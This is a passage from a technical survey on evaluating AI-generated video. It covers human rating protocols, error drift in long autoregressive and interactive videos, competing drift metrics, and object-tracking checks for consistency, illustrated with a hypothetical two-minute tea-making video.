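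Like ranking, comparing two videos spares raters from deciding what a score of 3 means, but the results are only relative. If a kettle vanishes in both videos, raters may call it a tie or choose the video with more realistic steam. The Elo calculation also counts "both good" and "both bad" equally, as half a win for each side, so the ratings can't show whether the highest-rated generator makes good videos.

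### What more raters can and cannot repair

Averaging more raters' scores reduces random error. *PVBench* (2026) averages the scores of ten trained annotators for each sample. If one rating of physics has a reliability of 0.543, as in the *Physics Question Scene Graph* pilot, the average of ten should reach about 0.92. For ranking generators, adding videos usually helps more than adding raters per video, because each new video also covers a new situation.

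Averaging can still hide a fault that only one rater reports, as it can in VideoPhy-2. If ten raters each have an independent 30% chance of noticing the spoon passing through the china, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Researchers benefit from this only if they keep the individual reports and check them, as the senior annotators did for Physion-Eval.

Adding raters does little to catch a fault that hardly anyone would notice under the same conditions. If each rater has a 1% chance of noticing the rising tea, ten raters have less than a 10% chance of finding it, and a hundred have only about a 63% chance. A better question would probably help more. PhyGround's continuity question asks whether the liquid avoids "disappearing or appearing out of nowhere", which directs raters' attention to this problem. But PhyGround asks it for only 28 of its 250 prompts, so every rater could still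 miss a liquid that rises unexpectedly in one of the other videos.

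## Drift: how errors build up in long and interactive video

Most of the ratings described so far come from clips shorter than ten seconds, which a generator can make in one pass. In a longer video generated autoregressively, an error too small to matter in a single clip can carry over into every later piece and grow.

### How errors feed back

In teacher forcing, the simplest training method, an autoregressive generator receives a stretch of real footage and learns to generate what comes next. Real footage has natural colours and faces that stay the same, so the generator is not trained to continue from video with errors. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If the first piece comes out slightly too saturated, the second continues from it and may add more saturation. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rolling Forcing*, call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*.

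A simple model shows how much depends on what happens to an inherited error. Let e_n be the error in piece n, b the new error that each piece adds, and r the factor by which the old error carries over:

e_n = r · e_{n−1} + b

A two-minute video contains 12 ten-second pieces. If each piece adds 1 unit of new error (b = 1) and halves the error it inherits (r = 0.5), the total levels off at about 2. If inherited errors carry over unchanged (r = 1), the total reaches 12, and if each piece amplifies them by a fifth (r = 1.2), it reaches about 40. All three generators would make equally good first pieces, so ratings of short clips wouldn't tell them apart.

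Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HiAR*, write out what a generator receives from the previous piece. If x is the latent that piece should have had, δ is its error, η is random noise and σ is the share of noise mixed in before reuse, the generator receives

(1 − σ)x + (1 − σ)δ + ση

Most generators finish each piece before starting the next, so σ is zero and the whole error carries over. Mixing in noise weakens the error, but it also weakens the correct information by the same factor.

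To save computation, generators also store numbers calculated from earlier frames, called keys and values, and use them to generate each new piece. *TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a corrupted patch in this store causes new errors each time the generator uses it. The method looks for patches that have changed abnormally since the previous piece, deletes them from the store and generates the piece again. People preferred the resulting videos for their lower drift, their motion and their overall quality. This supports the explanation, but the method also steadies the first piece with a separate technique, which may account for some of the improvement.

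*FreqForcing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined drift inside Self Forcing, a research generator trained on five-second clips. As a video went on, the signals that the network computed from its stored context grew steadily stronger and the colours drifted. The picture flickered at first and later became almost static. The average image quality score was 66.1 for one-minute videos and 61.5 for two-minute videos. If the first minute was equally good in both, the second minute averaged only about 57. An automatic score for the main subject's consistency hardly changed, from 96.9 to 96.3, so a developer relying on it would have missed most of the decline.

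A generator can also lose information without any loss of picture quality. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clip that ends with a girl facing away from the camera. If the next piece draws only on that clip, which doesn't show her face, the generator has to invent one when she turns round. The kettle disappears from the tea video for much the same reason. A rater needs an earlier frame of the girl to notice that her face has changed, whereas one late frame is enough to spot oversaturated colours.

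Errors build up most in long single takes. Chang and colleagues show a 30-second video from Kling, a commercial generator, in which the picture becomes too sharp and too saturated. They point out that a video made of several shots can start afresh at each cut. A cut doesn't help keep a character's face consistent, though, because the face still has to match the previous shot.

### What the remedies change on screen

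One remedy, Self Forcing, trains the generator on its own imperfect output. This helps in videos up to the length used for training, but Liu and colleagues report that severe errors still build up in longer ones. A rater who watches only the first five seconds of a longer video will see the generator's best output and miss the later errors.

Many developers also keep the first few frames in the store permanently, as an anchor. When Liu and colleagues removed the anchor from their generator, subject consistency over 30 seconds fell from 92.8 to 83.2. But *Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that anchored generators can rely too heavily on the opening. Later frames copy it, movement fades, and the picture sometimes jumps back to how it looked at the start. Raters will probably notice such a jump more easily than a slow change of colour, but they may not think to report the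 lack of movement.

*HiAR* takes all the pieces of a video through one denoising step before moving on to the next, so each piece continues from a neighbour that is still noisy. Even more noise in the neighbour reduced drift further, from 0.257 to 0.184 on Zou and colleagues' measure, but made the motion less smooth and lowered the picture quality. A rater would see fewer burnt colours but jerkier movement.

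Other remedies give the generator a longer memory. Lu and colleagues keep a running average of the frames that leave the store, weighted toward the most recent. Chang and colleagues bring back earlier clips whose prompts resemble the current one. When several match equally well, they prefer the earliest because it contains the fewest accumulated errors. This could restore the girl's face if the selected clip shows it. The remaining identity changes will probably occur mostly after long absences, when viewers also find it hardest to remember the earlier appearance.

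### Three measures of drift

To measure drift, researchers usually divide a video into segments and give each an automatic score, q, for how clean its frames look. They then summarise the changes in q in one of three ways.

Liu and colleagues take the absolute difference between the first and last five seconds of a 30-second video:

difference = |q_last − q_first|

Lu and colleagues divide a one-minute video into 30 segments of two seconds and calculate the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a segment's score from the average q̄:

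spread = √( Σ(q_i − q̄)² / n )

Zou and colleagues divide a 20-second video into five segments and fit a straight line through the scores:

slope = Σ(i − ī)(q_i − q̄) / Σ(i − ī)²

Here i is the segment number and ī is its average. A single drift score combines the slopes for several statistics, including sharpness, colour saturation and the similarity of neighbouring frames.

The table applies the three formulas to invented quality scores for three videos of five segments each.

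| Quality scores | Difference | Spread | Slope per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 | 8 | 2.83 | −2 |
| 62, 66, 70, 66, 62 | 0 | 2.99 | 0 |
| 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures detect the steady decline in the top row. For the video that improves and then gets worse, the difference and the slope are both zero, while the spread is slightly larger than for the steady decline. A viewer would notice the change in the middle, so the spread seems more accurate here. But the spread ignores the order of the scores. A video that improved from 62 to 70 would have the same spread and absolute difference as one that declined from 70 to 62, and only the sign of the slope would distinguish them.

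The video with a constant score of 55 gets a perfect result on every drift measure, although each of its segments looks worse than the worst segment of the other two videos. Drift figures should therefore be reported with average quality.

These disagreements also occur with real generators. All three studies tested CausVid and Self Forcing, two research generators built from Alibaba's Wan 2.1. Lower figures mean less drift.

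| Measure | Length of video | CausVid | Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (Liu and colleagues) | 30 seconds | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Spread (Lu and colleagues) | 60 seconds | 2.91 | 5.08 |
| Combined slopes (Zou and colleagues) | 20 seconds | 0.842 | 0.355 |

Self Forcing drifts less than CausVid on two measures and much more on the third. The tests also used different video lengths and prompts, so the formulas may not be the only reason for the disagreement. Self Forcing's videos may stay reasonably good for half a minute and then collapse, which would show up only in the one-minute test. In Zou and colleagues' test, CausVid's videos turned neon green and yellow. Their score counts saturation directly, but a neon picture can still be fairly sharp and clean, so a measure of those qualities could miss the change.

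The method of averaging also matters. Liu and colleagues report a difference of only 0.01 for their own generator across 200 videos. If they averaged the absolute differences for each video, nearly all 200 must have ended with almost the same score they started with, which would be surprising. If they averaged the scores before taking the difference, videos that improved could have cancelled out videos that got worse.

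None of the three measures would reliably catch the changing face in the tea video, because the frames stay sharp throughout. A person or tracking software has to compare the face at different times.

### Intended change and frozen scenes

Some long videos are supposed to change in ways that all the measures above might count as drift. If the prompt asks for a kitchen at sunset, for example, the room should get darker and redder. A camera that moves from a bright garden into a cellar causes the same problem. Unlike a quality score, a rater who has read the prompt can allow for such changes.

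*SNF-Bench* (Minar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using scenes in which it is clear what should move. A fixed camera films a river, a fire or falling rain. In the river scene, for example, the water should keep flowing and the bank should stay still. Software estimates the motion in the first seven seconds of a one-minute video and divides the picture into a moving region and a still one. It then measures how far landmarks in the still region have shifted by the end, how much that region moves along the way, and whether the expected motion continues.

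Minar and colleagues tested seven generators on 23 prompts. The table shows four of them.

| Generator | Shift of landmarks, % of picture diagonal | Background motion | Wanted motion, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Forcing | 7.8 | 3.7 | 1.17 → 0.29 |
| CausVid | 8.1 | 9.3 | 2.87 → 1.96 |
| Self Forcing | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.4 → 2.54 |
| Causal Forcing | 22.4 | 87.6 | 9.84 → 7.21 |

In an 832 by 480 pixel frame, these shifts are about 74 pixels for Infinite-Forcing and 215 for Causal Forcing. Infinite-Forcing keeps the bank steadiest, but its river has almost stopped by the end. Causal Forcing keeps the water flowing, but the landscape moves with it.

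Dynamic Degree, a common benchmark score for motion, measures movement anywhere in the picture. Causal Forcing scored highest of the seven and Infinite-Forcing lowest, the reverse of their order for background steadiness. Across all seven, the correlation between this score and background motion was 0.93. To check the cause, Minar and colleagues made the whole picture slide gradually sideways in existing videos. Their two background measures rose to 1.86 and 1.32 times their normal values. Dynamic Degree also rose, to 1.07 times its normal value, so adding this fault slightly improved the score.

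The benchmark has some weaknesses. If the background is already sliding in the first seven seconds, the software may classify some of it as water. It can't distinguish a river that keeps flowing from a short loop of the same ripples, and it doesn't check whether the water moves plausibly. Minar and colleagues ran all seven generators with the same settings instead of each developer's own, so some might do better in normal use.

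A generator can avoid drift by producing a still video, but such a video has no content beyond its first frame. Zou and colleagues noticed their generator's videos becoming more still during training. The training rewarded the generator for staying close to a larger model's most typical videos, and nearly motionless videos are easy to make and accumulate few errors. They added a term to the training objective to preserve motion. Lu and colleagues also encouraged motion, by giving more weight to training videos that a VLM had scored highly for it. Both groups tested what happened without their addition.

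| Version | Drift | Motion score |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, with the motion term | 0.257 | 0.686 |
| Zou and colleagues, without it | 0.218 | 0.445 |
| Lu and colleagues, with the motion reward | 2.51 | 64.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, without it | 1.77 | 43.8 |

In each case, the version with less drift also lost about a third of its motion score. A ranking based on drift alone would have put it first. *Speculative Forcing for Efficient Autoregressive Video Generation* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the generator LongLive. Using four denoising steps instead of one reduced the spread from 2.93 to 1.72 and the motion score from 49.6 to 39.2, although some of the lost movement may have been jitter.

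A generator can drift less without producing less motion. Lu and colleagues' full generator drifted half as much as Self Forcing over one minute and produced more motion. Low motion also doesn't guarantee low drift, because a version of their generator without the running average produced very little motion and still drifted slightly more than the full one.

Developers can also cause freezing by rewarding consistency. Some train a generator by rebuilding each of its videos as a rigid 3D scene and rewarding a close match. A running cat doesn't fit into a rigid scene, so its movement counts as an error, and the generator earns most by keeping the cat still. Ban, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Stream4D*, instead rebuild the video as a scene whose parts can move. They also add a reward for the amount of motion, m:

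g(m) = exp( −(m − 0.02)² / (2 × 0.01²) )

The typical amount of motion in videos made before this training is 0.02. A video with that amount gets the full reward of 1, and a video with either no motion or twice that amount gets 0.14. Other terms penalise jitter and tearing, so the generator can't get a high reward by shaking the picture.

When Ban and colleagues trained Self Forcing without any of the motion reward, the reconstructions matched the videos more closely (24.4 decibels, up from 20.3), but a judge model's score for preserved motion fell from 0.83 to 0.34. When they left out the reconstruction reward instead, the motion score rose to 0.98, but the judge model rated the videos more consistent than the untrained generator's only 24% of the time, compared with 82% for the full method.

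Five people also compared 150 pairs of 10-second videos from LongLive, with one judgement per pair. They preferred Ban and colleagues' version overall to two versions trained on rigid scenes, in 76% and 80% of comparisons. Against LongLive without this training, they preferred it overall 60% of the time but preferred its motion only 43% of the time. With 50 pairs in each comparison, neither the 60% nor the 43% is clearly different from an even split. The judge model chose its motion over LongLive's 63% of the time, so its result doesn't settle whether the training made movement less natural.

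Freezing resembles the avoidance described earlier, but in a long video it can start after the model has already shown correct motion. A glass may fall properly in the first ten seconds, and everything may stop a minute later. Raters therefore need to say whether the requested action continues to the end and whether the picture stays consistent.

### Interactive worlds

In an interactive world such as Genie 3, each user's commands produce a different video. Two people who start in the same room and walk in opposite directions soon see nothing in common, so the average of their ratings is weak evidence about any particular fault. Errors also have more chances to feed back into later frames. At 24 frames per second, a world generated frame by frame goes through 2,880 rounds of feedback in two minutes, compared with 12 for a video extended in ten-second pieces, though each round adds much less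 error.

Researchers can compare systems fairly by giving each one the same starting picture and recorded commands. Choi and colleagues did this with 200 scenes for LingBot-World 2.0, an interactive world model. Each scene has a route of five segments with random camera movements and speeds, and lasts 253 frames, or about 10 seconds at 24 frames per second. However, a fixed route tests only what lies along it. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) write in *Project Genie* that the first testers of Genie 3 found entirely new ways to use it. A test designed beforehand is unlikely to cover those uses.

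Choi and colleagues also apply Lu and colleagues' spread measure to these worlds. The score needs more careful interpretation here than in an ordinary video, because it may change when the camera turns from a detailed wall to an empty sky. Using the same route for every system helps, since the systems should then all show roughly the same scenery.

An interactive world also has to follow the user's commands. Choi and colleagues measure how far the camera's path departs from the commanded one. Small errors add up here too. If a user asks for four quarter turns and the camera turns only 70 degrees each time, it ends up 80 degrees short of where it started. If a user walks towards a wall, the camera should stop, but a measure based only on the commanded path would give a better score to a system that lets the camera pass through the wall.

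The clearest test of memory is to return to a place seen before. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a Google demonstration in which a character paints a wall and turns away, and the paint is still there when she looks back. A chosen example shows that the system can do this, but not how often. A fuller test would record several landmarks, send the camera away for different lengths of time and bring it back along a known path. The rater would first have to check that the camera had returned to the same position, since otherwise a missing landmark might just be out of view. The rater should also check that things that ought to change, such as drifting clouds, have changed, because a completely frozen world would also preserve every landmark.

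The length of the absence matters because The Decoder reports a one-minute window for Genie 3. The painted wall can still be among the frames in that window 20 seconds after the user last saw it, but not after 90 seconds. This may explain the conflicting reports of Genie 3's limit, since a world can keep looking coherent for several minutes while losing the details of anything out of sight for more than one minute.

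Most published figures for how long these worlds last come from their maker. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) states that the system stays consistent for "a few minutes" at 720p. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* also gives a limit of a few minutes for continuous interaction, and rules out sessions of several hours. Such durations, like the two minutes reported for Genie 4, are hard to compare without a stated standard for consistency. A two-minute figure could mean that the walls stay up for that long or that every cup stays on its shelf, and a robot trained to fetch cups would need a world that meets the second standard.

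## How people rate videos that last minutes

A rater can remember most of a ten-second clip while choosing a score, but by the end of a two-minute video, their memory of the opening has faded. The longer video also takes twelve times as long to watch. Researchers who ask people to rate long videos have to decide how much of each video to show, what to ask and when, and how many raters they can afford.

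Television engineers wrote rules decades ago for tests in which people rate video. The International Telecommunication Union publishes two of the best-known sets, ITU-R BT.500 for television pictures and ITU-T P.910 for multimedia video. In the simplest P.910 method, people watch one clip of about ten seconds and choose one of five grades from bad to excellent. BT.500 recommends at least 15 viewers and sessions of up to half an hour. Many of its methods also ask viewers to compare the processed video with the original. A generated video has no original, and ten seconds is usually too short for slow drift to become obvious.

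### Whole videos and excerpts

Showing raters only the part of a video where drift should be worst saves a lot of time. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did this to test a correction for drift in 50-second videos. Each of its 33 raters saw 15 side-by-side pairs of excerpts from seconds 40 to 50. For each pair, they chose the better video overall and the one that stayed cleaner and more stable. Watching all 15 pairs once takes two and a half minutes, compared with twelve and a half for the full videos.

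A rater who hasn't seen the start of a video can't tell how far it has drifted from it. Raters found SkyReels-V2, a competing generator, more stable than the corrected videos in 79% of comparisons. Yet SkyReels-V2 drifted more by Wang and colleagues' automatic measure (1.00 versus −0.16), which subtracts the image quality of the whole video from that of its first fifth.

Both results could be right, because the software compared each video with its own beginning, while raters could judge only whether the picture was stable for ten seconds. SkyReels-V2 may also have looked smoother because it runs at 24 frames per second instead of 16, and because the corrected videos can pulse slightly where one generated piece meets the next.

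Two of each rater's 15 pairs were catch trials, which compared a healthy video with a collapsed one to identify careless raters. Four of the six catch pairs had failure rates of 10% or less. But about half of the otherwise successful raters failed the other two, possibly because the collapsed picture looked like a deliberate style. Someone who had seen the same scene looking normal at the start would be less likely to make that mistake.

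Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMem*, showed raters whole videos. Their generator, OmniMem, searches all the earlier footage for relevant details as it makes each new piece. Fifteen raters each judged 50 sets of three 60-second videos, one from OmniMem and two from competitors, all made from the same series of six prompts. In each set, they chose the best video on each of three criteria: following the prompts, overall quality and long-range consistency. Long-range consistency included whether a subject looked the same when it returned after a long absence, which a ten-second excerpt can't test. Watching every video once, one at a time, would take each rater two and a half hours.

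A compromise would be to show raters only the first and last ten seconds. For a two-minute video, this would take a sixth of the time and let them compare the face at both ends. They would still miss the spoon, the rising tea and anything else that happened in between.

### Scores and comparisons

In *A²RD*, Do, Song and colleagues (2026) asked seven raters to score one-minute videos from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 meaning acceptable. A²RD is a system in which AI models plan a long video, generate it segment by segment and redo the segments they judge faulty. It averaged 4.68, and the best competitor averaged 3.93. These scores show that raters found even the competitor's videos close to good, which a comparison between videos would not show. But A²RD scored 4.89 for keeping characters consistent, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher.

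Zhao and colleagues' raters only had to choose the best of three, which avoids this ceiling. Guessing would give each generator about 33%.

| Generator | Follows the prompts | Overall quality | Long-range consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMem | 60.8% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| MemFlow | 24.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| LongLive | 14.9% | 12.4% | 25.9% |

A generator that came second every time would score zero under this rule. MemFlow might have been second in most sets, so LongLive's lead over it on consistency doesn't mean people would prefer LongLive if they saw only those two.

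*Tether the Subject, Release the Scene* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests TetherMem, a method that lets the background change while the main subject stays the same. Ten raters watched pairs of complete videos, each about 30 seconds long, and made 2,400 comparisons in total between TetherMem and eight competing methods. They could also answer that the videos were about equal or that they were unsure.

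Allowing ties made a large difference. When raters judged how much the scene developed, TetherMem beat one competitor, LongLive-RAG, 137 times, lost 25 times and tied 138 times. TetherMem won 85% of the comparisons if ties are left out, but 69% if each tie counts as half a win. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties, so their percentages may include many random choices between videos that looked equally good.

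Every pair in Li and colleagues' main comparison included TetherMem, so their raters never saw two competitors side by side. A statistical model fills in the missing comparisons. It gives each generator i a strength s_i and uses a single number ν to describe how readily people call a tie:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + 2ν√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = 2ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + 2ν√(s_i s_j))

With ν = 0.5, two equally strong generators would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If TetherMem beats one competitor narrowly and another easily, the model predicts that the first competitor would usually beat the second. That is reasonable, but it can be wrong if the two competitors have different weaknesses. The final score, called expected preference, is a generator's average result against the others, with a tie worth half a win. TetherMem scored 0.780 for overall preference,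 and the next best, MemRoPE, scored 0.640.

### One verdict or several

An overall rating may not show what people liked about a video. Raters preferred Wang and colleagues' corrected videos to Self Forcing's in 83.9% of overall judgements, but chose them as more stable in only 46.9%, which is about even. They evidently preferred the corrected excerpts for reasons other than stability.

Separate questions also prevent a frozen video from winning on consistency alone. Li and colleagues asked raters about technical defects, whether the subject's identity stayed the same, how the scene developed, progress towards what the prompt requested, and overall preference. They told raters not to count freezing, repetition, jitter or moving textures as progress. The generator Rolling Forcing had the highest identity score, 0.633, but scored 0.429 for progress, the average of the questions on scene development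 and progress towards the prompt. If Li and colleagues had asked only about identity, Rolling Forcing would have ranked above TetherMem, which scored 0.600 for identity and 0.769 for progress.

Do and colleagues had raters score videos on six criteria: character consistency, object consistency, consistency of surroundings, smoothness of transitions, story logic, and match to any reference pictures. A²RD came first on all six. It may be better on every criterion, but raters who give six scores after watching a video may also let one strong impression influence all six scores.

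More specific questions should reduce this problem. *NarrLV* (2025), a benchmark of storytelling in long videos, uses a VLM to write and answer questions about the narrative, and human raters could answer similar questions. These answers are easier to check than an overall score. As with the question lists for short clips, though, raters may have nowhere to report a fault that the questions don't cover.

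None of the rating forms used by Wang, Zhao, Li, Do and their colleagues has a separate question about physics. A²RD's judge model scores each segment for physical plausibility, but the form for human raters omits this criterion. These studies therefore give good evidence about drift and consistency but very little about whether long videos obey physical laws.

### Rating during or after viewing

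Wang et al. and Do et al. both told raters to watch before answering. The answers therefore depend on what raters remember, and people remember some parts of an experience better than others.

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. Viewers rated their feelings during each clip and gave an overall rating afterwards. The length of a clip had little effect on the overall rating, which seemed to depend on a few remembered moments. Other research on remembered experience finds that the most intense moment and the end count most. In *Recency and Duration Neglect in Subjective Assessment of Television Picture Quality* (2001), Hands and Avons found similar effects for picture faults. Poor quality lowered ratings more when it came near the end, and how long it lasted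 mattered little.

Suppose a rater's opinion of the tea video is 80 out of 100 for most of its length. It falls to 20 for the 2.5 seconds when the spoon passes through the cup, and is 60 for the last 40 seconds because of the changing face. The table compares the average rating over time with a simple model of memory that averages the ratings at the worst and last moments.

| What the rater notices | Average over time | Average of worst and last moments |
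|---|---|---|
| Spoon and face | 72 | 40 |
| Face only | 73 | 60 |
| Both, with the spoon in the china for 25 seconds | 61 | 40 |

When a viewer notices the spoon, the average over time falls by only one point, but the remembered score falls by 20. If the fault lasts ten times as long, the average falls by another 11 points and the remembered score stays the same. Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. An advertiser may care most about what the audience remembers, while a roboticist needs to know how much of the footage is wrong.

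BT.500 also has a method for rating a video during viewing. Viewers move a slider as their opinion of the picture changes, and a computer records its position twice a second. The tea video would produce 240 readings per viewer, five of them during the spoon's passage. Viewers need a moment to react, so the dip in ratings would come slightly late, but it would still show a researcher roughly where to look. The slider doesn't record what went wrong, and moving it takes some attention away from the video. The method is also poorly suited to drift, because there is no particular moment when a slowly changing face starts to look wrong.

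Raters could instead press a button whenever something looks wrong, then replay the marked moments before answering separate questions. They would have less to remember, and other people could check the times they marked. To judge drift, raters would still need to compare early and late frames directly.

### What each protocol would catch in the tea video

The table applies these protocols to the two-minute tea video. "Asked about" means a question covers the fault, though raters may still miss it.

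| Protocol | Spoon (0:14) | Rising tea (0:40) | Missing kettle (1:05) | Changing face and wall (from 1:20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: whole video, best of three | Possible, as an artifact | Unlikely | Asked about, as scene layout | Asked about |
| Wang and colleagues: seconds 40 to 50 | Not shown | Shown, but no question about it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Li and colleagues: whole video, five criteria | Possible, as a technical defect | Unlikely | Possible | Face asked about |
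| Do and colleagues: whole video, six scores | Unlikely | Unlikely | Asked about, as an object | Asked about |
| Slider during viewing | Brief dip if noticed | Unlikely | Dip if the viewer remembers the kettle | Unlikely |

Wang and colleagues chose seconds 40 to 50 because their videos ended there. The last ten seconds of the tea video would be no better, because the face and the wall behind it both look normal.

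The rising tea is the hardest fault to catch with any of these protocols. Raters would be more likely to notice it if the form for every video, whatever the prompt, included PhyGround's question about liquid appearing out of nowhere.

### Raters, prompts and hours

Suppose a developer wants five people to rate each of 200 two-minute videos. If each person watches every video once, viewing takes 200 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 minutes. If replays add half as much again, the total is 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. That is 100 half-hour sessions, not counting training or the time to fill in forms. With the 15 viewers that BT.500 recommends, the total would be 150 hours. Using ten-second excerpts would reduce the five-person total to about four hours.

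The published studies involve less viewing than a reader might assume from their totals. Wang and colleagues report 858 judgements, but these came from 429 viewings, because raters answered two questions each time they watched a pair of videos. Each pair got about five or six ratings.

The figures that Do and colleagues give for A²RD are harder to reconcile. The paper lists seven systems with 40 one-minute videos each and at least two raters per video. If two raters watched each video once, that would take 560 minutes in total, or 80 minutes per rater, but the instructions describe a study of about 30 minutes. Either raters did several sessions or skipped parts of the videos, or the study was smaller than it appears. The paper's stated reason for omitting agreement figures is that several videos had exactly two raters, but two ratings per video are enough to calculate agreement across a whole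 collection.

Li and colleagues tested whether raters were consistent by showing them some pairs a second time without telling them. Raters gave the same answer about overall preference in 90 of 120 cases (75%), and across all five questions in 433 of 600 (72%). If a quarter of a rater's answers change on a second viewing, one or two raters are too few to judge a video reliably.

Adding raters doesn't make up for a shortage of prompts. Li and colleagues' 2,400 comparisons come from only ten prompts, each used for three videos per generator. TetherMem's overall lead over MemRoPE was 0.140, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.273 when Li and colleagues treated all 30 combinations of prompt and video as separate cases. When they grouped the three videos from each prompt, the interval was −0.017 to 0.290, so the lead could be due to the choice of prompts. TetherMem's lead on progress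 held up under both calculations.

The same problem affects the 750 judgements per question in Zhao and colleagues' study, which come from 50 sets of videos. If the 15 raters largely agreed about each set, the study has closer to 50 independent results than 750. OmniMem's lead on consistency would be convincing either way. LongLive's smaller lead over MemFlow would be clear with 750 independent results but could easily be due to chance with 50.

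Some claims about automatic scores rest on ratings from even fewer people. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of generating long videos with 234 detailed prompts. Three experienced annotators rated a random 5% of the results, which would be about 200 videos if every method used every prompt. The automatic scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.71 for picture quality, but only 0.47 for whether characters stayed the same.

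Zheng and colleagues conclude that their scores match human judgement better than those of VBench-Long, an older benchmark for long videos. For following the prompt, the correlation with human judgement was 0.63 for their scores and 0.11 for VBench-Long's, and more raters would be unlikely to reverse that gap. For characters, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.41, which are too close to show which benchmark is better from this sample. Zheng and colleagues also set the weights in their automatic motion score using the same three people's ratings of 100 other videos. The score's correlation of 0.54 therefore shows how well it predicts those three people's opinions, and a different group might agree with it less.

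Human ratings of videos longer than a minute are even scarcer. Do and colleagues report improvements for videos of one to ten minutes, but their raters scored only the one-minute videos. The results for longer videos come from automatic measures, including a judge model designed to flag only obvious inconsistencies. Do and colleagues checked some of the judge's output by hand and agreed with 80% of it. At ten minutes, they tested A²RD on ten stories, with no competing system and no human ratings.

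## Checking by tracking whether objects and people stay the same

Software can reduce how much a rater has to remember from the tea video by saving an early image of the kettle or the face and comparing it with a later one. The comparison helps only if the software has tracked the right object and can distinguish a real change from a change in lighting or camera angle.

Checking that an object stays the same is harder when it leaves view or the video cuts to another shot. While a cup stays in view, software can follow it from frame to frame and look for a break. If the cup is hidden behind something or outside the frame, a check for object permanence has to work out where it should be when that place comes back into view. After a cut, the cup's old position and speed may be useless, leaving little but its appearance to go on. *Identity consistency*, whether a person or object remains recognisably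 the same one, can fail in any of these situations.

An object can also reappear in the wrong place or with a changed appearance. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) tests models that represent a scene in space and time. It uses 360-degree footage, which lets researchers extract any camera's view, so they know what should be visible when a camera turns back. They separately score whether the object is there, how far it is from its correct position, and how well it has kept its appearance. For example, a red kettle that reappears blue would pass the first test but score poorly on the third.

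### From detection to a flag

For the kettle in the tea video, a tracking check could work like this:

1. Detect the kettle. A detector draws a box around it in an early frame, usually from a written name such as "kettle".
2. Follow it. A point tracker such as CoTracker3 estimates where chosen points, for example on the spout and handle, have moved in each frame. SAM 2, a segmentation model, instead carries forward a mask, which marks every pixel that belongs to the kettle.
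3. Predict where it should reappear. When the camera turns away at 0:44, the software stores the kettle's place relative to fixed things such as the tap, and estimates the camera's movement from then on.
4. Match it by appearance. When the camera returns at 1:05, the software compares whatever stands in that place, and anything similar elsewhere in the picture, with the stored kettle.
5. Flag a gap if nothing matches although the place is in full view, or a mismatch if something is there but looks different.

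Masks tend to drift off their objects over time, so *FoundationMotion* (2025), which labels movement in videos automatically, gives SAM 2 new detections every fifth frame for hands and the objects they hold.

When a moving object goes out of sight, the software needs to predict when it will reappear as well as where. If a ball rolls at 6 pixels per frame behind a cereal box 180 pixels wide, its front edge should emerge about 30 frames after it reached the box. If it doesn't, the ball may have stopped behind the box, so the software can't be sure the video is wrong unless the box moves and there is no ball behind it. *iSEE* (2026), which trains a model to keep track of hidden objects, measures how often the predicted position overlaps the true one while the object is hidden, and how often the object is given its old identity again when it reappears.

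Comparing pixels with a reference video is a poor substitute for tracking objects and people. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on picture similarity by reproducing the unchanged scene, even if the hidden object never reappears. The paper treats such scores as secondary to human judgement.

Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, built a working check for generated videos of robots handling objects. A detector proposes boxes on every third frame, and a second model keeps the three that look most like the target in the first frame. SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, turns them into masks. The software then links masks in nearby frames, preferring the links with the lowest cost:

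cost = 0.75 (1 − s) + 0.25 d

Here, s is the similarity in appearance and d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes. The software rejects any link with s below 0.25 and bridges gaps of up to six frames. It then looks for duplicates (two similar, separate masks in one frame), a new copy that appears away from the original, and an established track that ends inside the picture before the video ends.

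This tracking covers only the object the robot handles, so Yang and colleagues take half of the final score from Gemini, which estimates from 16 frames the probability that any object has appeared from nowhere or been duplicated. On 880 videos, 177 of them with such a fault or a disappearance, a randomly chosen faulty video scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 95.7% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon achieved 91.9% from 16 frames without tracking, so tracking helped, but only by 3.8 percentage points. Tracking also estimates when the fault occurs, and the frame it reported was typically five frames from the one a person had marked.

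The same rules would miss the kettle. They don't count a track that ends at the edge of the picture as vanishing, because objects often leave the picture, and the kettle leaves that way at 0:44. When the camera returns, the kettle is gone, so there is no track to examine. RoboProbe's videos average about 109 frames, so long absences can hardly occur in them, but a check for a two-minute video needs the stored location.

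*World Consistency Score* (2025) suggests a simpler measure, the share of frames in which an object remains present after it first appears. If the kettle is on screen from the start until 0:44, it scores 44/120, or 37%. It would score the same if the camera had never returned to the counter, which would not be a fault. The proposal excuses absences when an object leaves the frame or goes behind something, but applying that exception requires the same estimates of camera movement and hidden areas as before.

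### How similar is similar enough

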